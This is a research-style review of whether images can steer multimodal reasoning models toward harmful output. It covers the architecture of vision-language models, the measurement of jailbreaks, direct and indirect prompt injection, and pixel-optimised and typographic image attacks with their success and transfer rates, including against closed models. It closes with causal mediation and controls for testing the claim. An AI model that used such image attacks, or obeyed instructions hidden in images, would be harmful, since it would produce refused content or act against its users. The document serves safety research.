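# Images as a route to harmful reasoning in multimodal AI models

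## Images, reasoning traces and the claim that one can steer the other

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph of a rash or a page of a tax form, type a question, and get an answer in text. More recently, developers have trained many of these models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model trained this way is called a multimodal reasoning model, and the text it writes before the final answer is called its reasoning trace.

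Developers train models to refuse requests for harmful content, and attackers look for inputs that get past this training. Some safety researchers argue that images help attackers because the content of a picture can turn a model's reasoning towards harm, or strengthen a harmful direction already present in the request. If so, image input enlarges the attack surface, which is the set of inputs through which someone can try to make a system misbehave. This argument combines several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how the model processes an image.

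### How an image gets into a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory textbook, describes three components that modern designs share: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that writes the output, and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use the image vectors.

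The image first goes to the encoder, which cuts it into small squares called patches and produces a vector for each. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3. An image of 896 by 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. The encoder passes information between patches, so the vector for one corner of a road sign also carries information about the rest of the sign. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 by 16 grid. This gives 256 visual tokens for the whole image, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

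These vectors still have the wrong format for the language model, so a small network called a projector converts them. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe training a compact open model at Microsoft. They first trained the projector alone on captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed, and then trained all three together. In Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's Qwen group (2025) uses a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single visual token. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, which preserves fine detail alongside more abstract content.

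After projection the picture has no special status. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors go into the language model's context just as the vector for any word would, and the model attends to both when it writes. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, puts this as a formula:

$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

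V stands for the visual tokens, T for the text tokens of the request, and Y for the output, a sequence of L tokens y₁ to y_L. The model generates one token at a time, and the probability of each depends on the image, the request and the output tokens before it.

Early-fusion models instead put image patches and text tokens through a single network from the start. Aneja and colleagues decided against this because it needs much more computing power, memory and data. The design with a separate encoder and projector remains common. *GroundAnything* (2026), for example, uses it to join the visual encoder of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released this year, to a small language model.

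### What reasoning training adds

A model without reasoning training goes more or less straight from input to answer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey of multimodal reasoning, give a formula for the alternative. With Q for a text input, S₁ to S_n for the reasoning steps and A for the answer, it amounts to:

$$P(A \mid Q) = \sum_{S_1, \dots, S_n} P(S_1 \mid Q) \, P(S_2 \mid S_1, Q) \cdots P(S_n \mid S_{n-1}, Q) \, P(A \mid S_n)$$

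Each reasoning step depends on the input and the previous step, the answer depends on the last step, and the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning the model could have written. In this idealised account, the input can influence the answer only through the reasoning.

In actual models, the tokens of a trace are output tokens like any others, so the formula in *LRCP* covers them too. The visual tokens V appear in every factor of that formula, including the ones for the final answer. An image can therefore affect the answer by two routes. It can change the trace, which then changes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly while the trace makes no difference. A harmful trace followed by a harmful answer is compatible with either route, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was responsible.

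How does a model come to write traces at all? Developers show it many worked examples of reasoning, or reward it for reaching correct answers (reinforcement learning), or do both. Aneja and colleagues list four orders in which to do this. A developer can:

- start from an ordinary language model and teach vision and reasoning at once;
- start from an ordinary language model, teach vision first and add reasoning later;
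- start from a language model that already reasons, and train it on images with reasoning traces throughout;
- start from a language model that already reasons, and mix examples with traces and examples without.

They chose the last option for their own model, which writes a trace for mathematics and science and usually answers directly when asked to caption a photograph or read printed text. The user can override the model's choice with a special marker.

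The order in which a model learns vision and reasoning matters because much of the evidence compares a reasoning model with its base model, the vision-language model that was trained further to produce it. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its reasoning models this way and distinguishes them from ordinary models prompted to think step by step. The comparison is cleanest where the developer taught vision first and reasoning later. Microsoft's model has no such base model, because the model it was built from could already reason but took only text. Qwen trained thinking and non-thinking variants of Qwen3-VL on differently formatted data, so they are closer to parallel versions of one model than to a base model and a reasoning model trained from it.

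Some models also return to visual material partway through a trace, so an image can enter after the reasoning has begun. Qwen trained Qwen3-VL, for example, to reason, call a tool and analyse the feedback before answering, a practice known as "thinking with images".

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually measure how well jailbreaks work by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test inputs to which the model gives a harmful answer. Test sets often contain hundreds or thousands of inputs, so researchers rarely read all the answers themselves. They use a judge model, a second language model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless.

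Fang and colleagues use a fairly typical scoring procedure. A text search gives a score of 0 to any answer that contains a stock refusal phrase. A judge model then applies written rules to score the remaining answers from 0 (no harm) to 5 (extremely harmful). An attack counts as a success if the answer scores 4 or 5. A rambling answer with some harmful content might score 3 and count as a failure, so the same answers can produce a different success rate under another judge or cut-off. Fang and colleagues also score the reasoning trace and the final answer separately when the model keeps them apart, which many studies don't do.

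A model that refuses every request will have a low attack success rate, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because something in it looks dangerous. An example is a model that won't suggest a recipe because there is a kitchen knife in the photograph.

### Two attackers

The attacker may be the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a direct prompting attack in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and treats jailbreaks as one type. The user supplies both the text and the image to get something the model would normally refuse, such as instructions for a crime.

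The attacker may also be someone other than the user. NIST uses the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone who controls material the model takes in while it works, such as a document or a web page. An image on that page, or an AI agent's screenshot of it, can carry the attack. The attacker usually wants the system to act against the user, for instance by leaking private data or pressing the wrong button. NIST traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. The weakness extends to images because visual tokens sit in the same sequence as the user's words.

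A malicious user can type a harmful request and needs the image only to make the model comply. An outside attacker does not control what the user types, which is normally harmless, so the image has to steer the model toward harm by itself. Most jailbreak tests concern malicious users, so a successful attack in those tests is only weak evidence that an outsider could succeed.

### One instruction, two kitchens

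Images can also matter to safety when nobody is attacking the model. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety checks for household robots, uses the example of an instruction to heat food in the microwave. If the camera image shows the food in a ceramic container, the robot should comply, but if the container is metal, following the same instruction would be hazardous. In a similar example from *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a robot is told to close a door while a cat is in the way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) named the general problem in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, which is that the words of a request may not be enough to tell whether it is safe, because that can depend on the pictured situation.

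The steering claim is that something in an image can lead a model's reasoning to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a robot is about to start a microwave with a metal bowl inside, and the bowl has a sticker with the words "microwave safe". In its reasoning trace, the robot notes the sticker and concludes that heating is fine, then presses start. Without the sticker, it would have noted the metal and stopped. A robot may also start the microwave because the image had too little influence on its reasoning, but that is a different failure. The sticker is a visual cue, meaning anything in an image that shifts the model's reasoning or answer, whether an object, a scene, a mark or written words. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), the cues are marks on an image that point to a wrong answer, and in another version a text hint does this instead. *SAVeS* (2026) studies cues in safety judgments, and its experiments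 with cues deliberately planted in robot scenes are discussed later.

The kitchen example also shows why developers cannot simply train a model to ignore images when it judges safety. The model needs to see the bowl to make that judgment, so it can also notice the sticker.

### The claim in four parts

Stated in full, the claim says that:

1. images add routes for an attack that text lacks (width);
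2. the content of an image changes the reasoning trace, in a harmful direction (steering or reinforcement);
3. the changed trace carries the harm into the answer (transmission);
4. reasoning makes the effect of the image larger than it would be in the base model (amplification).

Width is the least demanding of the four. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two routes through images. Changes to pixels that are too small for a person to notice can disturb the encoder, and the disturbance carries through the projector into the text. Words drawn into a picture can also work as a prompt. The pixel changes have no exact counterpart in typed text, but an attacker could type the same words that appear in the picture. Testing whether the model treats those words differently in a picture requires a matched text control, a text-only version of the input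 with the same content. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* that a benign image and a benign caption can become harmful together, so a filter that checks each separately would find no harm in either.

The second part covers two effects that are easy to confuse. Steering means that an image makes reasoning harmful when the text alone would have left it harmless, as the sticker does in the kitchen. Reinforcement means that an image makes a model more likely to go along with a request that is already harmful in the text. Zhou and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2024, when they observed that existing safety tests paired plainly unsafe text with images that served the attack, whereas their own requests became harmful only with the image. Neither effect requires a doctored image. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026)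 argues that ordinary scenes that fit the task can alter a model's safety behaviour while the intent of the task stays the same.

Transmission from trace to answer needs separate evidence because the two don't always match. The labelling scheme in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) allows for reasoning that looks benign before a harmful answer, and for the reverse. In the kitchen example, the trace might conclude that the sticker can be trusted, and the robot might still decline to press start. Transmission hardly matters if the user can read the trace and it contains dangerous instructions, because the user already has them by the time the model refuses.

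Amplification is the most specific of the four parts and the hardest to judge by intuition. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect it: extra reasoning creates more opportunities for hostile content to steer what follows. But a longer trace also gives the model more chances to notice that the bowl is metal. A reasoning model may give more harmful answers than its base model when both receive images, but that alone doesn't show amplification. If the gap is just as large with plain text, then reasoning training has weakened the model's refusals in general and has not increased the image's effect. The formal versions of all four parts, given later, have to rule out alternatives of this kind.

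## Why image input could give an attacker more to work with

In one sense, we can prove in one line that images widen the attack surface. But the proof is so general that we learn almost nothing about images from it, so the case depends on other arguments, whose premises could be false or could stop being true as models change.

### The inclusion argument

Let S(t, v) be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to text t and image v, and let ∅ stand for a blank image. An attacker who is free to send a blank image can do everything a text-only attacker can do, so:

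$$\max_{t,\,v} S(t, v) \;\ge\; \max_{t} S(t, \varnothing)$$

The left side of the inequality is the best attack with text and image, and the right side is the best attack with text alone. The maximum over a set can't be smaller than the maximum over part of it, so the inequality holds for every model. It would also hold if the attacker had a second text box or a longer message limit instead of an image. The two sides can be equal, for example when some text already gets a harmful answer every time and no image can improve on it.

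The inequality compares a vision-language model with itself, but people often want to know whether adding vision made a text-only model less safe. The two comparisons are equivalent only if the new model, given no image, behaves like the old one. This was true of two early open models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) explains that their developers left the language model inside them, Vicuna, unchanged. The developers of LLaVA, another early open model, however, trained its language model further when they added vision. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) paired harmful requests with an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower and found that a version of LLaVA complied with 4% of them. They suspected that the extra training had undone some of the model's safety training.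 If so, the extra training rather than the image explains the compliance, and the model also became weaker against text attacks.

The inequality also concerns the best possible attack, while real attackers use the best one they can find. Adding a particular image may even make an attack less successful. When Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak image in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, a later LLaVA model complied with 92% of harmful requests in text alone and 88% with the image added. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the attacker could have left the image out, but it does mean that the size of the gain must depend on some further fact about images.

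### Pixels can change by small steps

One possible reason is that effective attacks are easier to find in pixels than in words. An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can compute whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would make a harmful answer more likely. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so the attacker has to swap whole words and test the results.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made this argument soon after the first open vision-language models appeared. They tried to make models produce chosen toxic phrases. Image attacks succeeded every time on every vision-language model they tested. Against the language model Vicuna alone, the better of two text attacks succeeded in at most 8% of cases.

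Qi and colleagues compared the number of possible image and text inputs. A small image takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 and can have about 10^362,507 different sets of pixel values, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow 10^128 combinations. The count probably overstates the gap, since an encoder will treat many of those images alike. More importantly, a word must have one of the vectors in the model's vocabulary, while a visual token can fall anywhere between them.

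Two of the 2023 papers ran an optimised text attack alongside the optimised image. Qi and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 and checked the answers by hand, while Bailey and colleagues used LLaVA.

| Model and goal | No attack | Optimised text | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, requests about violence or crime | 50% | 24% | 84% |
| MiniGPT-4, requests for disinformation | 49% | 69% | 91% |
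| LLaVA, harmful requests | 4% | 82% | 92% |
| LLaVA, repeat the attacker's exact sentence | 0% | 13.5% | 100% |

Qi and colleagues gave their text attack the same number of tokens as the image and roughly twelve times the computation, and it still did worse. On LLaVA, though, the gap for harmful requests is small. Text even did better than images when Bailey and colleagues put no limit on how far the image could depart from an ordinary picture. The image attack's success rate then fell to 64%, perhaps because the image was overfitted to its training examples.

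The big difference is in the last row, partly because Bailey and colleagues counted only exact matches, and the text attack often produced the right sentence followed by stray words. Still, the main advantage of images seems to be precise control rather than extra compliance. An outside attacker wants that control, for instance to make an assistant email private data to a stranger. In a test of that kind, the best image succeeded every time and the text attack never did. An attacker might not need to control the whole image either, since a patch in a fixed position covering 7% of the pixels forced the exact sentence in 95% of trials.

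The best objection to the continuity argument is that the gap between image and text attacks may come from the search methods and not from the models. Carlini and colleagues tested this with puzzles that had known solutions. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, a small older language model, produce an unlikely word, then checked whether the text attacks could find any prompt with the same effect. The better attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. So when a text attack fails, it may well have missed text that would work. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search would narrow the gap. The 82% in the table fits that conjecture quite well, since it comes from GCG, a stronger text method that other researchers published later in 2023. Qi and colleagues also noted that no theorem guarantees the advantage of images.

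Defenders can make small changes to an image too. Qi and colleagues added noise to their attack images and had an image generator clean them up. For the strongest kind of image, this cut the share of toxic outputs from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the level with no attack. For a subtler image, the share fell less, from 54% to between 38% and 50%. There is no equally easy way to do this to a sentence. But some of Bailey and colleagues' images still worked after added noise and heavy compression, so cleaning is not a complete defense.

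### Do the images work on other models?

Most experiments so far assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, so an attacker would have to make the image on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed one.

Early results on transfer between models were mixed. An image that Qi and colleagues made using MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which contains the same language model, but only from 9% to 18% on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues found no transfer in their forced-sentence test, even with an image optimised against two models at once.

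Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) then ran a much larger test, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, with more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised against but had almost no effect on the others. Transfer didn't improve when models shared an encoder or a language model, or when the images were optimised against eight models together. Images did transfer partially between near-copies, meaning models that started from identical weights and differed only in some added training data. The harmfulness score of the near-copy rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Attacking eight near-copies of a target produced strong transfer, but someone attacking a closed model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

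This was surprising, because text jailbreaks do transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Take two networks that compute the same function but use different internal coordinates. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as w·φ(x), where w is a vector of weights. The second holds Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel out. An attacker who alters the input affects both networks identically. An attacker who adds δ to the internal vector moves the first output by w·δ but the second by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best choice against the first network, the ratio R of the second effect to the first satisfies:

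$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{H}$$

When H is 4,096, a common width for a language model, the second effect is typically under 2% of the first and is as likely to reduce harm as to increase it.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that text jailbreaks work like changes to the input, because text means much the same to every model. They suggest that jailbreak images work more like changes to the internal vector, because each model's projector maps images into that model's own coordinates. Their experiments fit this explanation. Text attacks optimised on two vision-language models reached success rates of up to 100% on others, although they failed completely on some. Attacks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised its output vectors directly.

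The projector can't be the whole explanation. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports the same failure in Chameleon, a family of early-fusion models, which have no separate projector. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture instead that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. They found that jailbreaking eight models with one image took no longer than jailbreaking one, which suggests that the optimiser can exploit each model's quirks separately without finding a weakness the models share. If that is right, the freedom that makes an image easy to optimise also makes it hard to reuse on other models.

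Researchers have since had more success. Cui and colleagues restricted how the image could vary and used a small open model to make a single image. They tested it on three closed models that are small or old, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, leaving out the most harmful requests. Average success rose from 20% to 32%. Some of that increase may come from wording that the attack adds to the request. On one of the open models they tested, the wording alone more than doubled compliance, and they report no such figure for the closed models. More recently, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes images, made with open models, that got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

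Image attacks that make a model misread a picture have transferred between models much better than those that make it accept requests it would otherwise refuse. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used public image encoders to make pictures that closed production models misread, even when the pictures were screenshotted. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a picture of a woman next to its altered copy and insisted that they were two people, citing their apparent genders. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also reports highly transferable attacks on frontier models. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), altered figures in a scientific paper raised the scores that AI reviewers gave it, including reviewers several times larger than the model used to make the figures.

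In 2023, Bailey and colleagues had already distinguished between attacks that change the content a model perceives and attacks that hide instructions in an image. A likely reason for the difference is that any two good models have to interpret a picture similarly, so they share the features that attacks on perceived content exploit. The results in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. Images that caused captioning and question-answering errors transferred well between related encoders and poorly between unrelated ones, even when the language model was the same.

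Misperception may matter more than jailbreaks for the steering claim. If an altered photograph makes a metal bowl look ceramic to a kitchen robot, training the robot to refuse dangerous requests won't help, because a request that is dangerous with a metal bowl will look safe to it.

### Refusals learned from text

Attackers may not need to optimise pixels. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, pictures containing plainly written words raised average attack success on five open models from 41% to 67%, close to the 71% achieved by their optimised image.

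A common explanation is that developers do most safety training on text, and that the refusals it teaches may not carry over when the same meaning arrives in a picture. This hypothesis needs three things to be true:

- safety training really did consist mostly of text;
- the model understands the picture well enough to act on it;
- the model's refusals depend partly on the form of a request and not only on its meaning.

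*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) gives early support. It used harmless-looking images, made with access only to the vision encoder, to bypass the safety training of several models that had learned their refusals from text. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that images jailbroke models equally fast whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training, but this is weaker support than it seems because an attacker with full access to the weights could jailbreak every model they tested.

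There is some evidence that models represent images and words with the same content in different regions of their vector space. Bailey and colleagues tried informally to give an image the same vectors as a chosen instruction, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. If refusals depend on the region that words occupy, a harmful picture might not trigger them. But the model's ability to follow instructions might depend on the same region, in which case a picture of a harmful instruction would also have less effect.

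A rival explanation is that training a model to process images weakens its refusals in general, as Bailey and colleagues suspected of LLaVA. Both explanations predict that vision-language models will comply with harmful requests shown in pictures. Only the generalisation hypothesis predicts that they will comply less often when the same request comes as text, so the matched comparisons discussed later are important for telling the two apart. The generalisation hypothesis also depends on a training choice that developers can change by including harmful images in safety training, so results from 2023 don't settle the question for current models.

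### Harmless parts, harmful pair

Suppose a developer checks text and images with separate filters, and a request goes through only if it passes both. The kitchen robot might receive one of two instructions ("start the microwave" or "describe what you see") with one of two pictures (a metal bowl inside the microwave or a ceramic one). Of the four pairs, only the instruction to start the microwave with the picture of the metal bowl is dangerous. To block that pair, the developer must block either the instruction, which stops the robot from heating food in a ceramic bowl, or the picture, which stops it from describing a metal one. Improving either filter doesn't help, because when the danger lies in the pair, separate checks must either miss some harm or refuse something harmless.

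An attacker also benefits from the number of possible combinations. A thousand harmless instructions and a thousand harmless pictures make a million pairs, and a tester who has approved every instruction and picture separately has not checked any of those pairs.

The combination argument is sound, but only against separate checks. It applies equally to two pieces of text, such as a harmless question and a harmless document that become dangerous together. It doesn't apply to a filter that checks text and image together, or to the vision-language model itself, which has both in the same sequence. The argument therefore supports a wider attack surface only where developers rely on separate filters, or where a model is worse at judging a picture and a sentence together than at judging two sentences. Whether models are worse at this is an empirical question that the images in *Jailbreak in pieces*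 don't settle. They look harmless to a person, but the encoder represents them as something else, so they are closer to disguised harmful content than to the truly harmless half of a pair.

### A trace puts the picture into words

A multimodal reasoning model usually starts by describing the picture in text, which becomes part of its reasoning trace. If the description is wrong, or repeats an instruction hidden in the picture, later steps can build on it as though it were established.

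A bad description is less serious if later steps check it against the picture. The visual tokens stay available throughout, so a model can in principle correct the error. Suppose each later step has an independent 10% chance of catching it. After ten steps, the error survives about 35% of the time. If every step relies only on the description, none will catch the error, and a longer trace will only add more conclusions based on it. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a model that misreads a picture once may well misread it again.

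This argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about refusals learned from text. If models refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures, a trace that spells out what a harmful picture contains should make refusal more likely, because it puts the harm into the form the model was trained to refuse. Both arguments can favour the attacker only if something else is also true. Perhaps safety training covers what users write but not what the model writes in its own trace, or perhaps the description leaves out the harmful part, so nothing in the text triggers a refusal.

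### What limits the gain

An attack that relies on a picture's meaning fails if the model misreads the picture. In their survey, Zhu and colleagues cite several results from 2024 and 2025 showing weak perception in models. In one, models did much better at visual reasoning when researchers gave them an accurate, structured description. Weak perception gives some protection against complicated harmful images, but that protection shrinks as models improve, and it doesn't stop attacks that work by causing a misreading.

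Images add little to an attack on a model that already complies with most harmful text requests. The LLaVA model complied with 92% of harmful requests in plain text, so adding an image could raise that rate by at most 8 percentage points. A high attack success rate on such a model is weak evidence about the effect of images unless the text-only rate is reported with it. Images could help more against models that resist harmful text requests well, but those are usually closed models, where attackers depend on attacks transferring from other models.

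Developers can also check the answer instead of the input. Instructions for making a weapon are the same text whether the request came as words or as an image, so a filter that reads only the output can catch them either way. This would remove much of the advantage that images give a malicious user seeking dangerous information. It helps much less when the harm depends on the scene. For example, a filter that reads only text can't detect the danger in "Closing the door now" when a cat is in the doorway.

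## What an experiment must show before the claim is established

A model may give more harmful answers when a request comes with a harmful picture than when it comes as text alone. The picture's content could cause the difference, but the mere presence of an image could also change how readily the model refuses, or the judge model might score answers about pictures differently. Even if the content is responsible, it may have changed the answer directly rather than through the model's reasoning. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to define the image's effect exactly, then choose controls and measurements that fit the definition.

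### Dividing up the image's effect

Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, write a reasoning model's output as two steps. Given an image I and a text w, the model produces a trace z and then an answer y:

$$p(z, y \mid I, w) = p(z \mid I, w)\; p(y \mid I, w, z)$$

The image appears in both factors, since it can act through the trace or directly. To measure the two routes separately, a researcher has to show the model one image while it writes the trace and another while it answers. Let h_ab be the share of harmful answers when the trace comes from image a and the model answers with image b in view. Here 0 stands for a harmless image and 1 for a harmful one:

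$$h_{ab} = \sum_z p(z \mid I_a, w)\; P(\text{harm} \mid I_b, w, z)$$

Three differences follow from this:

- The total effect of the image is h₁₁ − h₀₀.
- The part that passes through the trace is h₁₀ − h₀₀, where only the trace changes.
- The direct part is h₁₁ − h₁₀, where the traces stay the same and only the image in view changes.

An invented example shows how this works. With the harmless image, 20% of the model's traces are unsafe, and with the harmful image 60% are. An unsafe trace leads to a harmful answer 80% of the time, whichever image is in view. A safe trace leads to a harmful answer 10% of the time with the harmless image and 40% of the time with the harmful one. With the harmless image throughout, the rate of harm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. With the harmful image throughout, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%. The same arithmetic gives the two mixed cases:

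| | Answers with the harmless image | Answers with the harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from the harmless image | 24% | 48% |
| Trace from the harmful image | 52% | 64% |

The total effect is 40 points. Of these, 28 pass through the trace (from 24% to 52%) and 12 do not (from 52% to 64%).

This kind of split comes from causal mediation analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) defines a mediator as something on the causal path between an input and an output. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treated a language model's reasoning chain as the mediator between a problem and its answer, and later work on traces has used the same idea.

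The split depends on the order in which a researcher goes through the table. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measures the direct effect while keeping the original trace. Here, that is the change from 24% to 48%, or 24 points. Adding the 28 points for the trace gives more than the total of 40. The two parts overlap because the harmful image acts directly only after a safe trace, and it also makes safe traces rarer. If the direct effect is 24 points and the rest is assigned to the trace, the trace gets only 16. The trace therefore accounts for either 40% or 70% of the effect in the same data, so a study that reports one percentage should state which images it held fixed.

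Some researchers compute the mediated effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. The two parts then always add up to the total, so checking their sum can't show that either is correct. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) withdraws such a check from its earlier version, explaining that it tested only whether the computer had subtracted correctly.

The four parts of the claim require different evidence. Steering and reinforcement both require the harmful image to produce more unsafe traces. Steering also requires the text to be harmless and h₀₀ to be close to zero. The invented example is a case of reinforcement, since a request that leads to harm 24% of the time with a harmless image was probably harmful to begin with. Transmission requires h₁₀ to be higher than h₀₀. Width requires h₁₁ to be higher than the rate of harm an attacker could reach by typing with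 the same effort.

Amplification is a difference between two differences. If b₁ and b₀ are the base model's rates of harm with the same two images, then:

$$A = (h_{11} - h_{00}) - (b_1 - b_0)$$

Suppose the base model in the example goes from 10% to 50%. The reasoning model is more harmful with either image, but the image adds 40 points in both models, so A is zero. The result also depends on the scale. The image multiplies the base model's odds of harm by 9 and the reasoning model's by about 5.6, so measured in odds, reasoning training has reduced the image's effect. Amplification is much more convincing if it appears in both percentage points and odds.

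### Controls and the explanations they remove

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The same request as plain text | The words alone would have done it |
| A caption in place of the image | The same information would have had this effect in words |
| A blank or unrelated image | Any image at all has this effect |
| A harmless twin, identical except for the harmful detail | Something else in the picture is responsible |
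| The base model with the same prompt and images | The model responded this way before it learned to reason |
| A trace moved from one image to another | The image changed the answer directly and the trace made no difference |

Plain text is the most common control. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), for example, compares typed harmful instructions with pictures of the same instructions. The pictures raised attack success by 11.6 points on average. But removing the image can change more than the form of the request. Yousaf and colleagues point out that LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model, doesn't enter its multimodal thinking mode without an image. Comparing text with images in that model therefore also compares two modes of operation.

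Adding a blank image to the text condition can itself change how readily a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to requests that never mention one. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings, making refusal more likely in 10 and less likely in 7. One version of LLaVA refused 61.8% of harmful requests when they were sent as text, but only 29.3% with the blank image. An experimenter testing a harmful picture without a blank-image control could easily have attributed that drop to the picture's harmful content.

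The presence of an image seems to matter more than its appearance. An everyday photograph shifted refusals about as much as the white picture did, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings. Input length doesn't explain most of the effect. Zhang and colleagues also sent filler text with as many tokens as the image, and in 11 of 15 settings it didn't reproduce the shift. In the other four, they couldn't separate the effect of the image from that of a longer input.

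Their results also matter for measuring amplification. With reasoning off, the blank image had no clear effect on GLM-4.6V-Flash. With reasoning on, it lowered the model's refusals of harmful requests from 77.1% to 60.7%. The blank image made InternVL3.5-8B refuse less often with reasoning off and slightly more often with it on. A study of amplification that uses plain text as its baseline may therefore pick up a change in how the model responds to any image. The formula for A avoids this by comparing two images in each model.

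A caption control tests whether the picture's information has the same effect when it is given in words. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large model caption each picture, then gave reasoning models and their base models the captions instead of the pictures. Most became safer, though one Llama model became much less safe. Either result is hard to interpret by itself, because a caption may leave out the dangerous detail or spell out something the tested model would have missed in the picture. Someone has to check the captions for both problems, and ideally each caption should come with a blank image so that both conditions include an image and only the content differs.

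The harmless twin gives the cleanest test of a particular visual cue. In the kitchen example, the twin would be the same photograph of the same metal bowl without the "microwave safe" sticker. *Beyond What They Say* comes close to this design. It compares the same scenes with and without misleading marks, and keeps only the scenes that the model gets right without them. A critic could still object that any added mark distracts the model. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, address this by putting a cue, such as a thicker outline around one object, in both pictures. The cue points to the right answer in one picture and to the wrong answer in the other. In the kitchen example, the twin would then have a sticker reading "not microwave safe" instead of no sticker.

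Lou and colleagues, like Fang and colleagues, compare reasoning models with their base models. Both models must get the same prompts, because an instruction to think step by step could itself change how often a model refuses. Running the base model a second time with that instruction also helps separate the effect of writing out a trace from the effect of reasoning training. Neither run shows that learning to reason caused a difference, because any further training can weaken a model's refusals. Only a comparison with a model trained equally long on the same questions, without the traces, could show that.

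Experiments on models that use image tools need a further control to separate the effect of the tool's image from that of any earlier exchange. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) reports that attack success was lower when a model had requested and received an image from a tool before the harmful question arrived. Any earlier exchange might have made the model more cautious, so the experimenters replaced the tool's image with a text-only exchange. Attack success returned to about the level of direct questioning, which rules out that explanation.

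### Why moving a trace is an imperfect test

An experiment can produce the mixed cases in the table only by moving a trace from one prompt to another. Zaman and Srivastava did this with text-only models. They added a hint pointing to an answer that the model hadn't chosen, then paired the original question with the trace written under the hint, and the hinted question with the original trace. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the traces written under it made the hinted answer more likely, even when they never mentioned the professor. When the hint was in metadata, however, the traces of Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, made the hinted answer less likely.

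In one way, this method suits language models better than it suits medicine, where an unmeasured trait of the patient might affect both the mediator and the outcome. A model's answer depends on the image, the text, the trace and chance, so an experimenter who moves the whole trace controls everything that affects the answer through it.

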